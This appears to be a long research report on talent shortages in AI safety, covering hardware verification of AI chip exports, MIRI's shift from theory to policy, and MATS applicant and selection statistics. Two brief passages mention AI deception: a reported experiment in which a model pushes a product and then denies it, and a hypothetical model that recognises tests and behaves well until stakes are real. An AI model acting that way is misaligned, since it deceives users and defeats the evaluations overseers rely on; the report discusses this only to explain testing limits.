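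The key is vulnerable because the owner has the chip. Side-channel testers look for leaks, for example by trying to work out the key from the pattern of power the chip uses while it signs. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly in small tests. It would have to be extremely reliable in practice, since even 99.9 percent accuracy would mean 100 mistakes among 100,000 chips.

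A secure enclave is a protected area for running a program that the machine's owner can't read or change. Chip designers build enclaves, and side-channel testers try to break them. The H100 chip has one, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether enclaves can reliably prove which chip is replying or what data it is processing.

None of these methods works while a chip is packaged. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that delay checks can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. Tamper-evident packaging could help detect some of it by recording or reporting when someone opens or moves a shipment. Physical-security engineers design the seals and sensors, and test them by trying to open the packaging undetected.

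Smugglers can also fool inspectors who visit in person. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace the missing ones, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then switching a chip on and verifying its identity cryptographically, a test that a dummy server would fail.

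### Measuring what a chip has done

Workload verification means checking what a chip computed and how much. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how engineers could adapt these counters to enforce a licensed limit.

Even an accurate operation counter on every chip wouldn't be enough to catch an unreported training run. Suppose a treaty requires countries to report any training run above 10²⁵ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Each chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so 10,000 chips reach the threshold in 29 days. If the owner claims that the cluster serves ten separate customers with 1,000 chips each, every customer would appear to have used only a tenth of the threshold.

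To catch this, a verifier has to know which chips worked together and whether they were training a model or answering users' questions. That requires someone who understands how work is divided in large training runs, which people mostly learn at frontier labs. It also requires cryptographers who can design ways for the owner to prove what the chips did without revealing the model.

The most ambitious design, FlexHEG, puts a second processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors every instruction and data transfer. Building one would require chip designers, firmware engineers, cryptographers and physical-security engineers to work together, and testers to attack it through side channels.

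### Demand from Congress and Nvidia

New US legislation is the most likely source of demand for these skills. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final version of the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

The act would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. An earlier version, which Huizenga (2026) offered in June as an addition to the House defense bill, gives companies more options than this suggests. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* counts regular on-site audits, or signed statements from a trusted US company, as "chip security mechanisms" alongside delay checks.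 It also doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require location checks that need physical changes to chips. The final text may differ, though people familiar with the negotiations told Eastland that the changes were minimal.

Under Huizenga's text, the first rules are due within a year, which is too soon for a new chip design, so they would mostly create work for firmware engineers, auditors and compliance staff. The department would then assess stronger mechanisms within two years of the act becoming law, and again in each of the next three years. It could require new mechanisms up to two years after each assessment, so the last requirements could come about seven years after the act becomes law. Any new work for chip designers would probably come from these later requirements.

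The government itself would need few people. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add work equal to ten full-time jobs at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, at an average cost of $240,000 a year each. The work is writing rules, processing licenses, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, so few of the ten would need to be hardware engineers. The average cost appears to include benefits, but it is still below METR's minimum salary for technical staff.

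Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already uses network delays and data from the chips themselves to estimate where they are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips. But customers install the software themselves, on machines they control, so it needs strong protection against tampering before anyone could rely on it to catch a determined smuggler.

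The jobs Nvidia announced at the same time were in compliance and security. They include a chief compliance officer and, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a new team for national security and global intelligence. Nvidia may also be hiring engineers to improve the software, but the announcement is not evidence that it can't find them.

### The evidence on hiring

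There seem to be no public figures on how many hardware-security vacancies there are in AI safety, how long they stay open or how many go unfilled. The best evidence is expert opinion. 80,000 Hours places hardware and verification among the most acute needs in AI security, and Chaver estimates that only 20 to 30 people have contributed to verifying what computing power is used for.

Individual job advertisements provide a little more evidence. OpenAI and Lucid Computing have both advertised for hardware engineers, but OpenAI's job involves securing its own chips rather than proving anything to outsiders. Data on staff and past vacancies at RAND, IAPS and the hardware start-ups would be more useful, especially if it separated engineers who build devices from researchers who write about them, but nobody seems to have compiled it.

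A research agenda can list many unsolved problems without there being any funded jobs to work on them. Budgets suggest that the simplest method, delay checks, needs very few engineers. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of less than $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, $1 million pays for one engineer for two and a half years. Avellar and Grunewald also favor methods that don't need many more government staff, because the export bureau is short of money.

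Funders are looking for founders as well as employees. 80,000 Hours lists Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures as possible backers for new AI security organizations. Their interest suggests that some of the necessary employers don't exist yet, but it is weak evidence about whether they would struggle to hire.

### What keeps chip engineers out

Pay is an obvious barrier, though there is little evidence of how large it is. 80,000 Hours says that even nonprofits and small companies in AI security can match the pay of other security jobs. That comparison doesn't cover senior chip designers, who may also be giving up company shares.

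Hardware takes a long time to develop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that engineers need time to add features to leading chips without raising costs too much or harming efficiency or security. If a new design takes three years, a two-year grant ends before the engineer has a finished chip to test. Software researchers, by contrast, can run several experiments in a week and change direction after each.

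Chip companies also keep their designs secret, and their chips normally accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. An outside team can write a good location check for Nvidia's chips but can't add it to the firmware without Nvidia's help. Outsiders can more easily attack finished chips, build packaging, or make prototypes with programmable hardware.

Some engineers can't take the available jobs. 80,000 Hours says it helps to be able to work in the United States and get a security clearance, which excludes many foreign specialists. Under US export rules, sharing controlled chip technology with a foreign colleague can count as an export even when both are in the same American office.

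An engineer who leaves a chip company for a small start-up in compute governance may find that only three or four other employers want the same skills, which makes the move riskier. A strong candidate might reasonably refuse a well-paid job for that reason, and the employer could mistake the refusal for a shortage of engineers.

### Missing employers or missing engineers

Chaver thinks organizations able to build these systems are often missing outside the labs, which fits the hardware evidence fairly well. She suggests nonprofit research groups, start-ups and consultancies such as Amodo Design, which can build prototypes to a client's specification. A consultancy suits hardware work because it can keep engineers employed between short projects.

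The history of location checks also supports her. IAPS promoted the idea publicly, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, and Nvidia then developed it. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that ping-based tracking was two to four years away. Nvidia had a basic version by December. The company already had the engineers and the access to its own chips, so the main obstacle was probably a lack of reasons to build it.

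Other industries also train people in some of the harder skills. Makers of bank cards and game consoles have spent decades protecting secret keys from people who physically hold the device. Their engineers would still have to learn how AI clusters work and prepare for attackers with a government's resources.

A shortage of engineers could appear once funding arrives. Chaver says that groups building these systems need people who can attack them as skillfully as a state could, and there are probably few such people outside governments and their contractors. FlexHEG would need both these people and chip designers, and no large project has tried to hire both. For now, the field has a social demand shortage, meaning there is more useful work than funded jobs. A funder could test whether engineers are also scarce by offering five five-year jobs at chip-industry pay and publishing how long each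 took to fill.

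## How demand moved from theory to experiments, from the historical record

In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, was one of the main employers in AI safety. It wanted people who could prove theorems and had little use for engineers of any kind, including hardware specialists. It later recruited programmers, then put policy and communication ahead of technical research. Over the same years, most other technical employers came to want people who run experiments. MIRI's history is the best documented because it publicly explained when and why it changed direction, but it is only one organization.

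### When safety research looked like mathematics

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, which means working out in principle how a highly capable AI system, which nobody could yet build, should reason and make decisions. According to *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, the researchers believed that early theory would make safe systems easier to design later. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares told students who hoped to join that the work looked "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning." His reading list began with set theory, logic, the theory of computation and probability.

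One of the guide's problems shows why an experimenter would have had little to do. In it, an agent is a short program inside a larger program that represents its whole universe. The agent can output One, Two or Three, which lead to a low, medium and high payoff respectively. It is mistaken about which output leads to which payoff, so it outputs Two and gets the medium one.

Three looks obviously better, but the agent's code is fixed and can only ever output Two. In ordinary logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If *A* is the agent's output, both of these statements are therefore true:

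*A* = Three → the payoff is high

*A* = Three → the payoff is low

Logic alone can't determine which claim about what would have happened is correct. Running the program a million times wouldn't help, because it would output Two every time. An agent that reasons about its own code using only logic therefore can't compare its options. MIRI wanted a theory of "what would happen if" that avoids this problem.

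MIRI's hiring matched the work. Soares said people usually joined the team by attending a research workshop and getting to know the staff, or by solving an open problem and posting the result on a forum. Knowledge of existing AI systems mattered so little that an early version of the MIRI reading list had no AI textbook. Its author explained to a reader that modern AI's capabilities had little relevance to the open problems.

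### Programmers who didn't train models

MIRI added a machine-learning agenda in 2016. The next year, it started looking for "exceptional software engineers" and wanted to test some of its ideas in code (MIRI, 2017). MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) called for "people who natively think in math or code", with about the ability of a strong Google programmer. Applicants didn't need a doctorate, a machine-learning background or any research experience. By March 2019, the guide advised anyone with a software background to apply as an engineer, even if they didn't know MIRI's research.

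These engineers differed from the research engineers that labs want today. MIRI said it wasn't particularly focused on deep neural networks, the technology behind current models. Its new projects were partly an attempt to find a basis for AI that didn't rely on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains those models. The engineers would judge their work by checking whether a program's parts fitted together correctly or whether a proof held, so someone could be excellent at it without ever having trained a model.

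MIRI aimed to add about ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. Toward the end of 2018, the team had grown by two. A year later it had grown by eight in total, and a ninth person was due to start in February 2020, bringing the team to 20. MIRI had said it had the money to grow quickly if it could find suitable people, so the slow first year suggests a shortage. However, MIRI nearly met its target, and it probably caused some of the difficulty itself by keeping most of its research private from 2018, which it expected would make new researchers harder to attract and assess.

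The new projects didn't work. Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project he was most excited about had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them.

### From research to persuasion

After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI made policy and communication its priorities in 2023. MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier development. ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction. In a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, which MIRI included in its 2024 strategy update, the median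 forecast put human-level AI nine years away.

MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. Senior staff had considered refocusing the team or making it a separate group with its own restricted funding. By the end of the year, MIRI (2024) hoped to hire "a few more communications specialists and technical governance researchers", and it planned to expand its communications team again in 2026.

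MIRI therefore didn't replace its theorists with experimenters. Lisa Thiergart, who later co-led the SL5 task force, argued in a dissenting note to the strategy update that MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research. She wanted more empirical staff, but also theoretical frameworks that drew on MIRI's experience with agent foundations. She thought there was a greater need for technical arguments aimed at regulators and lab leaders than for philosophical ones aimed at the public.

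### Labs, and models worth experimenting on

The demand for experimenters grew elsewhere. In its 2018 update, MIRI counted only three other teams dedicated to the technical problems of alignment: the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Counting MIRI, two of the four teams were already inside labs. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) linked to DeepMind's plan for training AI systems on a learned model of what people want, and to a podcast on how machine-learning engineers could move into safety. Lab safety teams were interested in engineers at least four years before ChatGPT.

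Language models let those engineers test far more. Nobody could have run the Corvid experiment in 2015, because no model could hold a conversation well enough to push a product and then deny doing so. Once models could follow instructions, write code and lie, researchers could run experiments on many questions that had belonged to philosophy or mathematics, and labs built up the backlog of experiments they described to MATS.

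Experimental jobs depend on chips as well as salaries, which can make them less secure. If a lab reassigns its cluster, an engineer has much less to do, while a mathematician can keep working. OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in 2023 to solve alignment within four years, then disbanded it in 2024 after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

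### What the MATS cohorts show

MATS has run many cohorts and chooses mentors before participants, so it would be a good source of numbers on the shift if the categories in its public accounts didn't keep changing. In its review of summer 2023, MATS called itself mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, which assumes that advanced AI will come from methods much like today's. It preferred projects that often "touch reality," but it also supported some speculative work, including agent foundations, in case the main approaches turned out to be wrong.

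The only clear percentage is for the next cohort. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 52 percent of participants' presentations included interpretability research. MATS thought this was too much and planned to reduce it. The 63 participants worked on ten research agendas, some of them theoretical. One mentor, Vanessa Kosoy, develops a mathematical account of how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses is exactly right.

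A few popular mentors can change these figures a lot. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, took ten of the 63 participants. If each participant gave one presentation, about 33 presentations featured interpretability, and Nanda's group could account for nearly a third of them. The 52 percent therefore partly reflects which mentors were available rather than employers' demand for interpretability researchers.

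By 2026 the program was much bigger. MATS's *Summer 2026* page gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors but doesn't divide them by type of research. For the autumn cohort, theory was one of seven tracks, alongside empirical research, policy, security and others. Some tracks can have many more mentors than others, so theorists may not have got a seventh of the places.

Funders' calls for proposals have a similar weakness, because they list what a funder would like to receive, which may differ from what it funds. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, devoted most of its 2025 technical call to experiments on language models but left some room for theory.

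### Why demand moved

MIRI's history only partly supports the idea that employers lost interest in theory because it had stalled. The program Soares called a failure was the one that had needed programmers, not the older mathematical one. The agent foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and MIRI praised its work when the team left. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view during the 2025 fundraiser, called that team a "slam dunk" and said a later research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. MIRI's leaders did think progress was too slow, but they were judging it against how soon they expected powerful AI, and a research program that needs 15 years looks much worse when the people paying for it expect powerful AI in nine.

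Donor demand for measurable results was not why MIRI dropped theory. In 2020 it listed about $6.4 million in support, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, even though it published little of its main research and admitted that progress had been limited. In the year the theorists left, it expected to finish with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

Funders had more influence over what happened to theorists afterward. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, abramdemski (2024) wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured a grant. His case is notable because he was one of MIRI's best-known theorists, though a month is not a long search. Funders also affect who gets trained. Rocket and colleagues say that MATS's funding depends somewhat on how enthusiastic funders are about its mentors. If funders prefer experiments, a program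 that wants to grow has a reason to choose mentors who run them.

The growth of the labs explains more of the shift, because they own the most capable models and have the money to hire. But labs don't have to hire only experimenters. In 2018, MIRI described OpenAI's Paul Christiano as a top researcher working directly on the core problems, much as MIRI was trying to do. Labs also account for only about 18 percent of the postings on the 80,000 Hours board, and small organizations outside the labs preferred Iterators too in the 2024 MATS interviews. If the labs' interests were the main cause, these other employers should have kept a stronger preference for theory.

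The best-supported explanation is that useful experiments became possible, because this affected every kind of employer at once. It also fits the way the surviving theory moved closer to real models. Before the pivot, several MATS alumni at MIRI were doing what Ryan Kidd of MATS called "empirical agent foundations", which he wrote he would have liked to continue. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now uses mathematics to explain the behavior of neural networks. Timing adds only a little support, since labs were already recruiting engineers for safety work before language models became good.

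Much of the shift may also have come from the field growing rather than from employers dropping theorists. Theory clearly never employed many people. MIRI's entire research team, engineers included, was about 20 people in early 2020. Rocket and colleagues put the whole field at about 500 technical researchers four years later. If a field of 50 researchers (a number invented for illustration) included 20 theorists and grew to 500 by hiring only experimenters, theorists would fall from 40 percent of the field to 4 percent without any of them losing a job.

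### Will the experiments carry over?

Many theorists think employers have moved toward the wrong work. MIRI thought in 2024 that most alignment research avoided the central difficulties or assumed them away. Soares had already argued in 2015 that, although people often build something that works and understand it later, this was too risky for a system that might become far more intelligent than its makers.

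A simple calculation shows the limits of testing. Suppose a model behaves well in *n* independent tests. If its true rate of misbehavior is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, a researcher can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, but only for that model in situations like the tests. A more capable model might recognize that it was being tested and behave well until the stakes were real. It could pass all 3,000 tests, and the 0.1 percent figure would be almost useless for predicting its behavior in use. A proof that covered every system of a certain kind would still apply, as long as the model was of that kind.

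Theoretical results can fail to apply to the AI that labs eventually build, just as experimental results from weaker models can. MIRI spent years on foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, and then labs built powerful AI with gradient descent. Experimenters can also repeat their tests on each new model, so a finding only has to hold from one model to the next. This works well for problems that grow gradually, but badly for a problem that first appears in a model already capable of hiding it.

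One reader of MIRI's strategy update objected to its pessimism about theory. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and pointed out that conceptual breakthroughs in physics often came suddenly. If the guess is right, theory's slow progress is weak evidence that it can't succeed, and funders would have a reason to support more theorists with different backgrounds, whether or not any current employer wants to hire them.

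### Jobs for theorists now

There is still some demand for theory, but not much. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists a place at ARC's Berkeley offices for people with "a strong math background and mathematical maturity." ARC describes itself as a small research group. Even if it doubled in size, it would probably create far fewer jobs than Anthropic's safety and security teams.

UK AISI's Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers, is open to mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists as well as experimenters. Such grants can increase the amount of theory much faster than the number of jobs, because a professor who wins one already has a post and may hire only one researcher for two years. The project could still bring in people who would never apply to a safety organization, which matters if theory has been held back by having too few independent thinkers.

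In the 2024 MATS report, yams and colleagues saw few opportunities in theoretical work that isn't tied to current AI methods, and thought the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors. Connectors usually run experiments as well, so a surplus of them wouldn't necessarily mean a surplus of theorists. But when MATS asked one interviewee whether the organization could use another person with big ideas, the interviewee said "the ideas would have to be really good." Some forecasters expect people who can set research agendas to become more valuable as coding agents improve. That would help theorists who can turn their ideas into work for others, but would do little for those whose ideas nobody yet knows how to test.

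## Who applies, according to training programs and employers

Nearly a third of applicants to MATS's summer 2026 program chose theory as one of their research tracks, about two and a half times as many as chose compute infrastructure. These figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of a set of unsigned analyses from May 2026 that appear to be internal work on how MATS selects people. The analyses sit outside MATS's main website, and some of their written conclusions contradict their own tables. But their figure for the size of the summer cohort matches MATS's public one, so the tables are probably more reliable than the commentary.

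People who apply to MATS may be further along than most who want to enter the field. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says people with no other experience have little chance of getting into MATS. It suggests they first try BlueDot's courses, ARENA's training course or SPAR, another mentorship program.

### What applicants bring

Most applicants to MATS are well educated. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 28 percent of applicants for winter 2026 were at doctoral level, up from 20 percent for summer 2024. Another 36 percent were at master's level and 35 percent at bachelor's level. The source's commentary claims that applicants are becoming less formally qualified, apparently because the doctoral share falls to 8 percent for summer 2026. But that summer's percentages add up to only 75, so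 data on about a quarter of the applicants seem to be missing. It's also unclear whether "doctoral" includes students who haven't finished.

Degrees are some evidence of research training. They don't show how many years someone has spent in industry, or whether they have ever maintained production software or secured a cluster. The tracks people chose give a better idea of what they want to work on:

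| Track, summer 2026 | Applicants | Passed the first screen | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 95% | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 87% | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 90% | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 91% | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 77% | 2.2% |

The rows overlap because 2,203 people made 3,465 choices. Someone who chose both theory and empirical research and then joined an empirical project counts as an offer in both rows.

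Compute infrastructure is the closest of the five tracks to hardware and systems work, and only six of its applicants received offers. That may be because MATS had few mentors for them. But the number of mentors shouldn't affect the first screen, in which a language model was used to reject applicants clearly below a minimum standard. This screen rejected 23 percent of compute infrastructure applicants but only 5 percent of empirical applicants. Either the compute infrastructure applicants were weaker on average, or a screen designed for a research program was bad at identifying good systems engineers.

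### More graduates than research jobs

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, many of them quite junior. Its author hasn't published the count behind this estimate. The review finds very few programs that train people for AI security, although MATS's autumn 2026 program has a Systems Security track.

The 80,000 Hours job board gives a rough idea of how many jobs these graduates could apply for. It had about 125 AI-related postings a month in 2025 and early 2026, or 1,500 a year. If 32 percent were research jobs outside policy, as in the count covering the past three years, that is about 480 a year, or one for every four or five graduates.

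The true ratio could be quite different. One posting can lead to several hires, and many jobs never reach the board. Some graduates return to a doctorate, while others move from one fellowship to the next, a pattern called "fellowship hopping" in the forum post on talent pipelines. If everyone did two fellowships in a year, 2,000 graduations would represent only 1,000 people. But graduates also compete with experienced researchers and with people who never did a fellowship.

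In 2025 Christopher Clay argued that the field's training programs produce too many researchers and too few people for other work. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. He thought this made research look like the only way in, and that people who might have been excellent at policy or management gave up after failing to become researchers. Those who got through a research fellowship had an advantage when they applied for management jobs, because employers took the fellowship as proof of commitment.

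Someone with long experience of technical hiring disagreed with the last point, replying that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, but a manager from outside usually can't learn enough of the technical side to set priorities well. Clay said the reply had changed his mind, presumably about this point rather than his whole argument.

Clay based part of his claim that other skills are needed more on the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum survey, which covered the whole effective altruism movement and provides little evidence about AI safety teams. He was also comparing research with non-research jobs. Programs can train too many people who can run a small experiment while labs still can't find enough who can run one inside a huge codebase.

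The apparent surplus of Connectors, who originate new research agendas, is a narrower version of the same problem. In 2024, yams and colleagues noticed that many aspiring Connectors were applying to MATS and similar programs, while few employers wanted one. They didn't count these applicants, and said only that the field was "potentially" attracting too many. Status may be part of the attraction. Their interviews suggested that people in the field admire anyone who can present a complete theory of how advanced AI will go wrong, even though such theories are very hard to get right.

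MATS has since selected mostly Iterators, its term for fast experimenters. In a 2025 comment, *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a MATS staff member thought the share of strong Connectors in each cohort had fallen, although their number had risen as the program grew. The comment describes the people MATS admitted, so the surplus of Connectors among applicants could still be as large as before. The 687 people who chose theory in 2026 are a poor measure of how many Connectors there are, because theorists and Connectors are often different people.

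### What is missing, and how long it takes to learn

The table compares common types of applicant with what employers want from them. The types are simplified, and nobody has counted how many applicants belong to each. Nobody has measured how long applicants take to learn the skills employers want either, so the third column reflects the opinions of employers and people who run or study training programs.

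| Typical applicant | What is missing | Time to close the gap | Evidence for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student with papers | Work on large shared codebases | Years, for a lab's production systems | MATS's 2025 interviews |
| Good experimenter from another field | Knowledge specific to AI safety | Six months or more | 2024 interviews by yams and colleagues |
| Recent fellowship graduate | Proof of independent work | Often more than three months | Some employers in MATS's 2025 interviews |
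| Aspiring Connector | Research judgment and well-tested ideas | Probably years | Opinions in the 2024 interviews |
| Machine-learning researcher moving into security | Practice in defending systems | Years | One author's judgment in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* |
| Security engineer new to AI | An understanding of how models work and fail | Unknown, but less than the reverse move | 80,000 Hours' opinion |

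Applicants struggle with large codebases partly because few have had to adapt how they write code to how long it will be used. Employers told MATS that this was one of the skills they were missing. A script that tests this week's idea can be rough, but code that ten colleagues will use for a year needs tests, documentation and a sensible design.

The three months in the table is how long employers had watched someone, not how long that person took to become independent. A fellow might be able to work alone from the first day and still need a year to convince an employer. MATS's main research phase lasts ten weeks, but some fellows get an extension of six months or more, which gives them time to choose a second project themselves. Most fellows probably don't change much in ten weeks. yams and colleagues wrote that much of MATS's success comes from choosing the right people, and that it would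 rather take applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than teach a fast learner from scratch.

An Iterator can develop research judgment by running many experiments and discussing the results, while a Connector needs long conversations with experienced researchers. Both depend on senior people, whom employers say they lack. But willing mentors are less scarce than good ones, since MATS accepted only 27 percent of mentor applicants for winter 2026.

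The security estimates are the least certain. The forum post groups information security with communications and complex management as skills that take years of practice and are hard to find in people willing to move into AI safety. Anthropic's product engineers did useful security work within two or three months, but they had specialists to direct them, which a nonprofit's only security engineer would not.

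### Whether selection misses good engineers

Employers would see the same empty posts if capable people were applying and programs were turning them away. MATS's scoring system for empirical research shows how this could happen to engineers. It calculates

score = 0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*S*,

where *R* is research skill, *T* is technical ability and *S* is soft skills. Software engineering makes up only 30 percent of *T*, so its weight in the final score is 0.35 × 0.30, or 10.5 percent. On a ten-point scale, raising software skill from 4 to 10 adds 0.63 points, while the same improvement in directly relevant research adds 3. If the research experience is in a distant field, MATS multiplies *R* by 0.6 as well. These weights make sense for a program that trains researchers. But a lab that wants an excellent engineer with some research ability shouldn't assume that MATS has already found the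 best ones.

Scores on the coding test used for three earlier cohorts predicted admission fairly well. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a successful applicant had a higher score than an unsuccessful one 70 to 78 percent of the time. But among those admitted, the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

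The analysis concludes that MATS should stop relying on the test. That may be right for choosing researchers, but the test could still identify good engineers. Each correlation covers only 57 to 71 people, all of whom MATS had admitted. Anyone admitted despite a poor coding score was probably outstanding in another way, so the test could work well across all applicants and still appear uninformative among fellows. The mentors rated subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, none of which directly measures software engineering.

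The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings only slightly better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that all the information MATS had collected, taken together, explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the differences in ratings in the three cohorts. A fellow's project and relationship with the mentor also affect the rating, and those can't be predicted from an application. Still, many people just below the cutoff could probably have done as well as some just above it.

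The results of rejected applicants who tried again give some support to this. About a quarter of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 15.2 percent of them were ranked as candidates by at least one mentor, compared with 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Among those who reached the final stage of the empirical track, the figures were 25.9 and 14.6 percent. Some returning applicants may have been good enough the first time, and others may have improved. The weakest rejected applicants may also have given up, which would raise the average of those who came back.

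Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because reviewers find it hard to judge their achievements. According to MATS (2026), references from AI safety organizations were more closely linked to selection than any other type of reference. They were only modestly linked to later ratings, and most of that link disappeared once other information was included. An engineer who has spent ten years at a bank can't easily get such a reference. The person who disagreed with Clay about managers recalled hiring four people who didn't look especially committed to the cause, and thought the team might have passed over two or three of them if the reviewer hadn't understood what made them unusual.

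Employers told MATS that a structured evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering speed, independence, judgment and communication, would reduce this uncertainty. It would help fellows, but not engineers whom no mentor had seen at work. Mentors would also need to give more precise ratings than they do now. Those who think well of a fellow tend to give high marks on all four measures, which makes it hard to tell whether the fellow is better at research or at carrying it out.

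### Too little experience, or the wrong kind

If academic experience were the main thing missing, fellows should have improved as more applicants came with doctoral training. But in MATS's analyses, average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. According to the 2025 staff comment, mentors' ratings had risen consistently, along with coding scores and job placements, but that comment covers a longer period. It starts in 2022, when MATS accepted a third of its applicants, compared with about one in 20 more recently. Mentors may also grade more strictly because they expect more than they used to.

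Industry experience might matter more, but the MATS figures can't be used to test that. Hume's hiring test at Anthropic is evidence against strictly requiring it, since several of his team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree. His team could presumably supervise them. A small nonprofit with no senior engineer may need someone with five years' experience for a job that a gifted graduate could do at a lab. This would also explain why almost half the openings in the June 2026 hiring snapshot were for senior roles, while fellowships mostly produce junior candidates.

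A mismatch between applicants' skills and employers' needs explains the shortage better in security and hardware, where few people apply and few programs offer training, than in research engineering. Three-quarters of MATS's summer applicants chose empirical research, so most of them want to do roughly the work that employers need. They may still work too slowly, depend too much on a supervisor or have too little experience with shared code to be hired.

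### Engineers who don't apply

The time it takes to apply may deter some suitable engineers, though data on applicants can't show how many never apply. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes one person who spent 22 hours on an application to MATS for winter 2026 and didn't get an offer. The general form took 4 hours, applications to particular mentors took 13, the coding test took 2 and a work test took 3. A student applying to several fellowships can reuse many of the answers, as yeedrag recommends, and so gets more benefit from the effort than a busy engineer who wants only one job.

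Pay is another obstacle. The autumn 2026 program offers $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. This is generous for most students, but Anthropic's alignment job pays at least $29,000 a month. Someone with a mortgage and a good job at a software company would also have to quit, or negotiate ten weeks off, without knowing whether the fellowship would lead to an AI safety job.

Some people with useful experience don't think of applying. In a comment on the forum post about talent pipelines, a mid-career employee of a traditional grantmaker recalled being vaguely aware of AI safety for years. A Coefficient Giving job advertisement on LinkedIn prompted this person to take it seriously, apply unsuccessfully, and then take a BlueDot course. This is only one case, and the person wasn't an engineer, but it suggests that ordinary job advertisements can reach people whom fellowships miss.

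An employer could investigate the shortage by advertising one engineering job both through AI safety groups and on general technology sites, then giving every applicant the same anonymous test. If applicants from the general sites passed as often as those from the safety groups, the field would have been looking for engineers in too few places. If they did well on code but badly on designing experiments, the field would be short of people who can do both.

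### Where graduates go

Figures on alumni are the best evidence against a severe mismatch. According to the 2026 review, MATS says that 80 percent of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and 10 percent founded organizations. Clay also got about 80 percent by combining figures from several programs, but he warned that this number might be unreliable. The review says the share is probably lower for short or remote fellowships.

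Successful graduates are more likely to answer surveys, which can make these numbers too high. MATS's own analysis warns that its 2025 alumni survey was voluntary and should be treated as an upper limit. If a share *r* of alumni reply and a share *p* of those have found work, the true share of all alumni lies between

*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

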